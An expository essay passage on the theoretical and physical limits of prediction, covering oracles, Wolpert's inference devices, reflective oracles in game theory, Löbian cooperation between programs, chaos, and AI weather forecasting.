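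Waiting to see what a program does is no substitute for predicting it, with or without an oracle, and the waits get longer with each stronger oracle. *More on Higher Order Busy Beaver Functions* (Cao, 2025) defines Busy Beaver numbers for every level of oracle, and the numbers at each level eventually exceed any computable function of the numbers one level down.

### Plans with a limited number of queries

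The theorem still allows a good deal of self-prediction. If a plan makes at most a known number of queries to an oracle, a civilization with the same oracle can always determine whether the plan ever stops.

1. Ask the oracle whether the plan ever either stops or reaches its query. If it does neither, it runs forever.
2. Otherwise, run the plan until one of these happens. If it reaches its query, put that question to the oracle.
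3. Write the answer into the plan's text in place of the query. The result is an ordinary program, so one more query settles whether it stops.

This prediction takes up to three queries, and predicting a plan that makes at most k queries takes up to 2k + 1. The predictor can therefore use more queries than the plans it covers. A version of D built from it would also exceed the k-query limit, so the predictor would not cover D and the contradiction does not arise.

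A civilization could use this method to forecast what its research institute will have done by a given date, as long as it knew the institute's rules, the maximum number of queries the institute could make by then, and everything the institute would learn from outside. It would have no general method to determine whether such an institute will *ever* do something. It could only guess "never" and change the guess if the event happened. It could do better for particular institutes. If the rules include a closing date, for example, the civilization could easily prove that the institute will close.

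### Forecasts that arrive too late

A correct forecast of a decision is of little use if it takes longer than the decision itself. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) proved that a forecast must sometimes take longer. He models a decider as a Turing machine that answers yes or no, and assumes that computers can simulate the laws of physics. Each decider has a deadline, measured in computing steps, and failing to answer by then counts as "no".

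Every decision made by a deadline is predictable, because a program can run the decider and see what it does. But no general predictor can always finish within the decider's own deadline. If one did, a new decider could use it to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, still within the deadline, which would make the prediction wrong.

A hypercomputer would violate Lloyd's assumption about physics. An ordinary decider would become predictable, since one oracle query would establish whether it answers "yes" by its deadline, however distant. The argument still works for deciders that use the oracle themselves, if each query counts as one step. A forecaster with the same oracle could get through a plan's stretches of ordinary computation quickly, but no method could predict the outcome of every plan faster than carrying it out.

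Lloyd's proof shows that a general method for predicting decisions must be slow for some of them, which may be rare or contrived. It doesn't establish his further conclusion that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do. A decider that counts to a trillion and then answers "no" is slow but very easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, while his wife already knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. The proof also limits only the number of steps, not how long each one takes, so a fast enough computer could simulate a brain in full and finish before the brain did.

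### Predictions that the subject defies

The machine D has to calculate a prediction before it can do the opposite. If someone announces the prediction, doing the opposite takes almost no computing power. For example, a circuit could read the prediction and turn a lamp on if the prediction is "off", and off if the prediction is "on". Let f(p) be the lamp's state after prediction p is announced. An announced prediction is correct only if f(p) = p, and neither "on" nor "off" satisfies this. A halting oracle could calculate f, but there would still be no correct prediction to announce.

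This limit applies only if the prediction reaches the subject in time and the subject is willing and able to do the opposite. A predictor could avoid the problem by sealing its prediction in an envelope. It could also announce a false prediction. A subject that always defies predictions is easy to control, because anyone who wants the lamp on only has to announce "off".

Some announced predictions come true even though they influence people. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can be correct if the vote share varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose publishing a forecast of p for a candidate leads to a vote share of 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 50% then produces a result of 50%.

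Philosophers have used similar cases in debates about free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued, partly from Gödel's work, that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future behavior. In 1960 Donald MacKay considered a person whose brain is entirely mechanical and whose choice an observer has predicted. Believing the prediction would change the person's brain from the state the observer had studied. The observer might allow for this change and find a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it. But its truth would then depend on that belief, so the person would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that, before choosing, the person does not have to accept any prediction of the choice.

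MacKay's argument is about what the person has reason to believe, and the observer could still be right every time. A prediction can account for the effect of the subject's learning it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, points out that engineers routinely deal with such feedback in adaptive control.

In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that a person who wanted to be unpredictable could defeat a prediction without being told it, by repeating the predictor's calculation and then doing the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that this assumes both parties have enough time to finish. The predictor has to follow the person's reasoning, including the person's copy of the predictor's calculation, and the person has to complete that copy. Some person might have enough time to copy any given predictor, and some predictor might have enough time to follow any given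 person, but it does not follow that both could have enough time in the same contest.

Their reply is decisive when only the predictor has an oracle. The person cannot, in general, repeat a calculation that depends on the oracle's answers, so a civilization that kept its predictions secret could foresee the choices of weaker agents. It would still need a complete description of each agent and its surroundings.

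### Measuring a system from inside

An exact description of a system's present state is hardest to obtain when the system includes the predictor. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

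In the classical case, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, which includes the observer. Suppose the observer has ten bits of memory and the whole system has 13 bits. The system has 8,192 possible states, but the observer has only 1,024 possible records, so at least one record must correspond to eight or more states. Adding memory doesn't help, because the extra memory is part of the system too.

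The limit assumes that the world outside the observer can differ while the observer's own state stays the same, so it would not apply if every external fact left a trace inside the observer. It also rules out only complete knowledge of the present, so an observer might still know everything about the system that matters for a particular decision.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to reach a similar conclusion about the observer alone. It shows that an observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly. This is a demanding standard, since the method of observation has to give the right result in every state the observer could be in. Some physicists go further and hold that a quantum system cannot measure itself at all. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that others dispute whether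 the existing theorems prove this, and adopts the claim as an axiom instead.

Even in a simple deterministic world, measurement can leave an observer without information that no computer could supply. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) describes an observer that uses one particle as a pointer to measure the position of another. The pointer's unknown initial momentum disturbs the result. The observer could measure that momentum with another pointer, but that pointer's momentum would also be unknown, so the regress never ends.

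*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies a more capable observer in the same model, one whose record includes its entire physical state. If this observer starts with only partial information about its measuring system, it can learn at most half of the measured object's variables. In general, observers in the model face tighter limits when predicting the future than when working out the past. A halting oracle would not help them, because it would give them more computing power but not the data they lack.

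### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's theorems on *inference devices* apply to every kind of computer, including oracles. An inference device is anything that someone can set up to answer a question with "yes" or "no". Formally, it is a pair of functions on the possible histories of the universe. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup and Y(u) is its answer. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees that the answer is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ. The definition doesn't specify when the answer comes, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

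For every device, there is a yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly, such as whether its own answer will be "no". Wolpert gives a physical version for a deterministic universe. Each possible state of the universe at 11 a.m. in which the device displays "yes" leads, by the laws of physics, to a state at noon. At 10 a.m., the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of these noon states. If it displays "yes" at 11, the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside. Either answer is wrong, even if someone has loaded the correct answer into the device's program.

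Another device could answer this question. But Wolpert (2017) explains in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that a team of devices with an overseer is itself a device, so the team also has a question it cannot answer.

Wolpert points out that people usually want to infer particular quantities, and for any one quantity, some possible device can infer it despite the theorem. His proof uses a question about the device's own answer, so the result doesn't limit a weather forecaster unless the forecast affects the weather. A civilization that based its policies on an oracle's forecasts would face this limit more often, because the forecasts would help determine the events they were about.

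Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is "no". If Bob is right, his answer matches Alice's, but if Alice is right, her answer is the opposite of his, so they cannot both be right. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. A civilization could perhaps have one office that foresees the conclusions of every other office, but no more than one.

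This result rules out guaranteed success, but the limit can disappear if even a small chance of error is allowed. Wolpert constructed two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracy as close to perfect as desired, because the combinations of setups that cause errors almost never occur. If the setups are statistically independent, a substantial limit returns. Wolpert scores accuracy so that 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. For two devices that each have two equally likely setups, the product of their scores is at most 1/4. If they do equally well, neither can score above 1/2, or be right more than about three-quarters of the time.

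## How equally powerful agents can predict one another

Wolpert's Alice and Bob could not both be sure of predicting each other. Players in a game face the same difficulty whenever each one's best move depends on what the other will do. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If the second player is going to choose heads, the first should choose heads too, but then the second should switch to tails, and so on. For any pair of definite choices, the loser would have won by switching, so the players can't both have predicted correctly. Running each other's code doesn't help either, because each program would have to run a copy of the other running a copy of itself, and neither would ever finish.

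A halting oracle does not end this regress, because its answers about players that consult it are not guaranteed to be correct. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about probabilities and sometimes answers at random.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program T and a threshold p between 0 and 1, and it asks roughly whether T outputs 1 with a probability above p. The answers must satisfy two conditions:

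1. If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
2. If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may answer either way or at random. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, this happens only if the probability of a 1 is exactly p. A user can find the probability of a 1 as precisely as it likes by trying different values of p.

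If T might run forever, the definition constrains the oracle's answers less. Suppose T outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. In the stricter version of the definition, it switches from 1 to 0 at a single threshold in between, as though T always finished and output 1 with that probability.

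Random answers prevent the contradiction that made the predictor H fail. Consider a program M that queries the oracle on whether M's chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − a equal to 0. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − a equal to 1. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle answers like a fair coin and M outputs 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives a = 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

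### Why a reflective oracle exists

A consistent answer for M does not guarantee that one oracle can satisfy both conditions for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can, using a fixed-point theorem. Imagine an infinite table that lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to every query, and every program's probability of outputting 1. Two rules determine which tables may follow a given table:

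1. The new answer to each query must fit the old table's probability for the program in the query.
2. Each program's new probability must be the average of the old table's probabilities for the states it could be in after one step of computation.

A table that is one of its own permitted successors describes a reflective oracle. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists if, among other conditions, any mixture of two permitted successors is also a permitted successor. Allowing random answers meets this condition, because at an exact threshold the rules permit any probability from 0 to 1. For M, the first rule requires the answer 1 if a is below 1/2 and 0 if a is above 1/2. An oracle limited to definite answers cannot satisfy this, but one that answers at random can, with a = 1/2.

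### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

An agent with a reflective oracle needs only one query to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the actions' expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that simulates the consequences of both actions, including the other players' behavior, and outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

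In matching pennies, let s be the probability that the first player chooses heads and t the probability that the second does. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player's expected payoff is t from heads and 1 − t from tails. The second player's is 1 − s from heads and s from tails.

- If t were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, making t equal to 0.
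- If t were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails. The second would then always choose heads, making t equal to 1.

So t must be 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that s is 1/2. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Knowing the correct odds doesn't give either player an advantage.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this type play a Nash equilibrium in any one-shot game with finitely many players and options, if the payoffs are rational numbers. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is the outcome under some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. For example, two drivers approaching each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle would make both keep left, another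 would make both keep right, and a third would make each choose a side at random, so that they would collide half the time.

### Building one from a halting oracle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, gave a procedure that approaches a reflective oracle in the limit. It numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it proposes answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the proposal already breaks either condition. If no refinement of an earlier proposal passes, the procedure goes back and replaces that earlier proposal. Each stage has only finitely many possible proposals, so its proposal eventually stops changing.

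This reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a civilization with a halting oracle could calculate the reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy and use random bits to produce the answers. The reflective oracle would be weaker than the halting oracle. If a program could use the reflective oracle to solve the halting problem, it could calculate, instead of asking, how the reflective oracle would answer a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite. The program's output would not be random, so the reflective oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong. A similar argument shows that no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle.

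The guarantee covers only programs that use nothing beyond coin tosses and the reflective oracle. Players who could also use the halting oracle directly could calculate the reflective oracle's odds and act against them. To predict one another, they would need a reflective oracle for machines that also have a halting oracle. Both proofs also work for such machines, and a second-level oracle would be enough to build this reflective oracle.

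### The grain of truth problem

Players who don't know one another's programs must learn how the others behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by the rules of probability, and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, which means roughly that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

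Equally powerful agents are hard to make predictable to one another because each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the others. Prediction requires a collection of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same collection.

Some small sets of strategies contain a best response to any beliefs about which of them the other player is using. One such set comes from the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player in that round whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. The set of all computable strategies also lacks it,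 because a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally uncomputable, as it is for AIXI.

Leike and colleagues found a large collection that works. It consists of all strategies that a program can carry out with one particular reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. A weighted mixture of the whole collection belongs to the collection, so a program with the oracle can calculate a player's beliefs. The program can also find a best response by comparing actions as E does. Ties between actions can prevent a halting oracle from finding AIXI's exact choice, but the reflective oracle still gives an answer when actions tie, and either action is equally good.

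*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary oracles cannot provide an optimal predictor that belongs to the class it predicts. The optimal predictor for everything that programs with a given oracle can generate is only limit-computable with that oracle. Programs with the next oracle up can compute this predictor, but they can also generate more, and the optimal predictor for this larger class is again only limit-computable with their oracle. With a reflective oracle, the optimal predictor does belong to the class it predicts.

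Kusum also proved that this predictor learns rules that govern only part of a sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no rule. Joint AIXI could fail to learn this pattern, but the reflective predictor's probability for the correct repeated bit approaches 1. The expected number of times this probability falls below 0.9 is at most about 35 for each bit needed to describe the rule, plus a constant. A player with the reflective predictor could therefore learn the regular part of an opponent's behavior even if no program could generate the rest.

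### How play converges

The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met, but it did not prove this or construct the required mixture of strategies. It also incorrectly stated that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, supplied the construction and the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024).

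Their theorem uses the *ε-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the players know which repeated game they are in, and each plays a best response to beliefs that cover the whole collection. Then, for every positive ε, the probabilities of future play almost surely become and stay close to those of some ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. The theorem does not specify how long this takes.

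Bayesian players who must also learn what game they are in may never learn to play the best responses to each other. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always chooses heads. Each could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But both have dogmatic priors, like the one that kept AIXI inactive, so neither ever deviates, and the first player wins two-thirds of the rounds forever.

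Thompson sampling solves this by making the players explore. If all the players use it and start with suitable beliefs about every environment that programs with the shared oracle can generate, then the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1 over time. This holds in any computable game, even if the players do not know at first that anyone else exists. A machine with a halting oracle could run these strategies. However, the players may respond badly in situations that never arise, because they cannot learn about them.

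Several earlier theorems had suggested that no rich collection of strategies could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the collection, some deterministic one makes only moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective collection violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to predict what the t-th program on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy therefore eventually makes a move that this one would never make.

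Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random real numbers to the payoffs. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so the players don't randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit each other. The reflective solution avoids this because its class of games is countable and excludes such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Convergence in matching pennies therefore relies on exact ties, which small disturbances to real payoffs might remove.

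### Reflective universal inductors

In November 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduced an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. This single predictor is a weighted mixture of programs that may consult an oracle about the predictor itself. The oracle answers whether, after a given history, the predictor assigns the next bit a probability above p, and it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. The paper proves that such a predictor exists for a wide range of weights, including Solomonoff's. The table compares the two kinds of oracle.

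| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for a reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any program with access to the oracle | The one shared predictor |
| Probability that a program never answers | The oracle assigns it to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | It drops out of the mixture |
| Players' starting weights | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Queries per bit of output | Unlimited | At most a number the program fixes in advance |
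| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers finitely many steps, though the number can grow |

Agents in this framework predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. When two copies of the same program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each has a reason to cooperate if it expects the other to make the same choice, even though the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

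The paper proves that its agents converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does approximately what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can be wrong about the results of actions it never takes.

### One oracle for everyone

The convergence results for groups of agents with oracles assume that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. If one driver's reflective oracle favored the left and the other's favored the right, the drivers would collide every time, even though both oracles satisfied the definition. Reflective oracles can also differ in strength. The definition doesn't specify how an oracle must treat programs that never output anything, so an oracle could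 encode the answers to the halting problem in how it treats them.

A single civilization could choose one list of queries and one order for trying proposals, run the 2016 procedure on a halting oracle, and connect all its agents to the result. Two civilizations without contact would have no reason to make the same choices. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle may be more plausible for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. An agent that uses an oracle to predict its own future actions also avoids the problem, since it only has to agree with itself. Sharing an oracle also matters less against weaker opponents, because the collection for every reflective oracle includes all computable strategies.

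### Cooperation by proof

Agents can also predict each other by proving theorems about each other's programs, which doesn't require a reflective oracle. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues used this approach to get programs to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

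When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, which seems to restart the regress. Löb's theorem resolves this. Under the theorem, axioms that prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S also prove S.

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so S is true.
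3. Step 2 relies only on how the programs work, so the axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs do not need identical text. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Its main weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting.

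An ordinary program can't carry out FairBot's rule exactly, because it might search forever without finding a proof. It can instead search for proofs up to a fixed length, and a version of Löb's theorem still gives cooperation if the limit is high enough. A halting oracle removes the need for a limit. This works even if the opponent uses the same oracle and so isn't an ordinary program, because a search for proofs about the opponent is still an ordinary program.

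In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, working from an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov, used a halting oracle this way in a general model of choice. The world is a program that contains the agent, and the agent has the source code of both. It follows three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff such that the axioms prove "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
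3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step prevents a proof that the agent will not cooperate from causing it to defect. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so axioms that proved the agent would not cooperate would also prove "if the agent cooperates, it gets nothing". The agent might then defect, which would make the original proof correct. With the first step, the agent would respond to such a proof by cooperating, so no such proof can exist if the axioms prove only true statements.

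Suppose this agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, and each gets 3 points if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. The world program runs the same agent for both players, so it follows from the axioms that cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1, and the agent cooperates. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* connects Slepnev's model to provability logic, the logic of what can be proved from a set of axioms. Barasz and colleagues used provability logic to analyze FairBot.

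The proofs that Slepnev's agent needs do not always exist. If the axioms establish no payoff for some action, the agent's rule gives no answer, and Slepnev noted that this often happens when the players' situations are not symmetric. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that the third step also assumes the agent can always compare two payoffs, so the algorithm fails when payoffs are real numbers. Proofs are most useful when the players can gain by cooperating and their programs are similar enough to reason about. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a shared reflective oracle still gives both players the correct odds.

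## Predicting the physical world: data, chance and computation

Wolpert's theorems are little obstacle to predicting planets, storms and blocks of metal, because these do not respond to forecasts. Forecasts of them fail for four other reasons, and a halting oracle would remove only the last two.

| Why the forecast fails | Example | Would a halting oracle help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or imprecise data | Where Earth will be in its orbit 200 million years from now | No |
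| Physical randomness | When a given radioactive atom will decay | Only in calculating the odds |
| Too little computation | Whether a new compound will superconduct at room temperature | Yes |
| Undecidable long-run behavior | Whether a ball will ever leave an idealized pinball machine | Yes |

### How far ahead the data reach

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. After a time t, an initial error has grown by a factor of e^(λt), where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time when this happens gives the forecast horizon:

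T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error)

Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T, however precise the measurement already was.

For the solar system, that stretch is about 10 million years. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, calculates that an error of 15 meters in Earth's initial position grows to 150 meters after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometers, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Predicting Earth's position for 200 million years would require knowing its initial position to within 1.5 nanometers. Many physicists suspect that lengths shorter than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters, have no physical meaning. Knowing the initial position to within a Planck length would extend the horizon to about 460 million years, less than a tenth of the Sun's remaining lifetime.

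Some other facts about the planets can be predicted further ahead. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) gives a similar rate of error growth, but its title describes the orbit as stable. Earth's position along its orbit becomes unpredictable long before the orbit's general shape does. Even the shape of Mercury's orbit is uncertain, and Mercury could collide with Venus before the Sun dies. An oracle could calculate the exact odds of that collision for any range of starting positions, but it couldn't narrow the range.

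In weather models, errors grow far faster. The two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose model errors doubled every five days. If a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown eightfold, that gives 15 days. In newer models, errors double in about one day. If the starting error is a thousandth of what forecasters can tolerate, the horizon is then ten days, and each further digit of precision in the starting data adds only 3.3 days.

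### Flows with a finite horizon

The formula assumes that λ stays the same however small the initial error is. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this assumption fails for some fluids, and that better data can never extend their prediction horizon beyond a fixed time.

Air moves in swirls of many sizes. Errors in small swirls double faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to the larger swirls. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from swirls 500 kilometers wide to swirls 1,000 kilometers wide, half as long to spread from 250 to 500 kilometers, and so on. Each time observers measure swirls half as wide, they extend the forecast by only half as much as before. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds ten. Real air has a smallest swirl size, because viscosity smooths out very small swirls, but in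 this example measuring swirls narrower than a millimeter would add less than a thousandth of a second to the forecast.

Lorenz proposed that such a fluid is formally deterministic but that no observer could distinguish it from a random one. Palmer, Döring and Seregin's *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz meant this absolute barrier when he spoke of the "butterfly effect", and that ordinary sensitivity to small errors is a weaker effect.

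Lorenz's own model is a poor guide to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The main objection, reported in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a different kind of turbulence. The model also left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. Simulations that include these processes put the limit at around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

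### What AI forecasts reveal about the weather

If forecasts improve while using much the same observations, missing data did not cause all the earlier errors. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes such an improvement. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted track, strength and wind structure as well three days ahead as earlier models had two days ahead, a gain that usually takes about a decade. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September the model was also predicting the tracks of the 2026 season's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

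The model uses data on a grid of 28-kilometer squares, which Google DeepMind says is a hundred times coarser than the grids traditional models use. It learned from records of nearly 5,000 storms and about 20 terabytes of global weather data. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Earlier forecasts lacked the extra day because their methods were imperfect. A civilization with an oracle could search for the program of a given size that best fits past storms, and so make many such gains at once. Only better observations could then reduce the remaining errors.

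AI models could also mislead people about the two-week limit, because small disturbances grow more slowly in them than in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The researchers tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables predicted them about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the full data. The first group had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth.

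A real weather model, Pangu-Weather, showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour version makes 24 predictions to cover each day and its errors can accumulate.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the limit most directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial data in another AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and in a subset with longer adjustments, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than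 Lorenz thought.

The method needs to know the future weather, so it can't find the right adjustments in advance. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's own flaws. At four days they reduced its errors by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Longer forecasts needed finer adjustments. Standard 32-bit numbers were precise enough for about 14 days, and going further took 64-bit numbers. That fits the horizon formula, in which extra days require extra digits. The study makes a limit of exactly two weeks doubtful, but it doesn't show that any feasible set of instruments could measure the atmosphere to that many digits.

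### Three black holes

For some systems, the digits needed for prediction may not exist. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. The masses usually follow complicated paths until one escapes. They ran each of 1,212 starting arrangements forward until the escape and then backward. If a simulation did not return to its starting point, its errors had grown too large.

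At ordinary computer precision, about half the runs failed. The researchers then increased the precision to as many as 70 digits and found that the share of failures f follows a simple rule, where ε is the relative error:

log₁₀ f = 0.029 · log₁₀ ε + 0.15

Each extra digit therefore fixes only about 6% of the runs that still fail. Boekholt and colleagues applied the rule to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about one parsec (3.26 light-years, or roughly 10⁵¹ Planck lengths) apart. Setting ε to 10⁻⁵¹ gives f ≈ 0.047, so nearly 5% of such trios need starting positions more precise than the Planck length.

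The figure applies to trios with no overall rotation, and the calculation uses Newton's law of gravity instead of Einstein's. The other 95% are predictable in principle, though predicting many of them would take extremely precise data. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) found that predictable and unpredictable starting positions are mixed together at every scale it examined, down to differences of 1/320 of a Planck length. In a predictable region, a tiny disturbance doesn't change the outcome.

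### Chance, disturbance and late signals

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, such as the decay of a particular atom in the next minute. An oracle could calculate the probability to any number of digits, and Solomonoff induction could learn it from data, but neither would reveal whether the atom will decay. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but they don't let observers inside the universe make better forecasts.

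Chaos can quickly turn quantum uncertainty into visible differences. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, would therefore exceed a centimeter by the twelfth bounce.

More careful measurement can't extend the forecast indefinitely, because measuring a position more precisely makes the momentum less certain. For a 100-gram ball that travels for about a second between bounces, the best compromise between the two leaves an uncertainty of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters in where it will hit. That grows to a centimeter in about 21 bounces. In practice, the random motion of atoms in the bumpers would spoil the forecast sooner.

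Some of the data also can't arrive in time, because no signal travels faster than light. Anything within one light-year of Earth today could affect Earth within a year. If a star 100 light-years away emitted a dangerous flash 99 years ago, the flash is now one light-year away and will arrive in a year, but nobody on Earth can have seen it yet. Warning stations closer to the star wouldn't help, because their messages would travel no faster than the flash. Astronomers could still estimate the danger from the star's earlier behavior.

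### When the data are good enough

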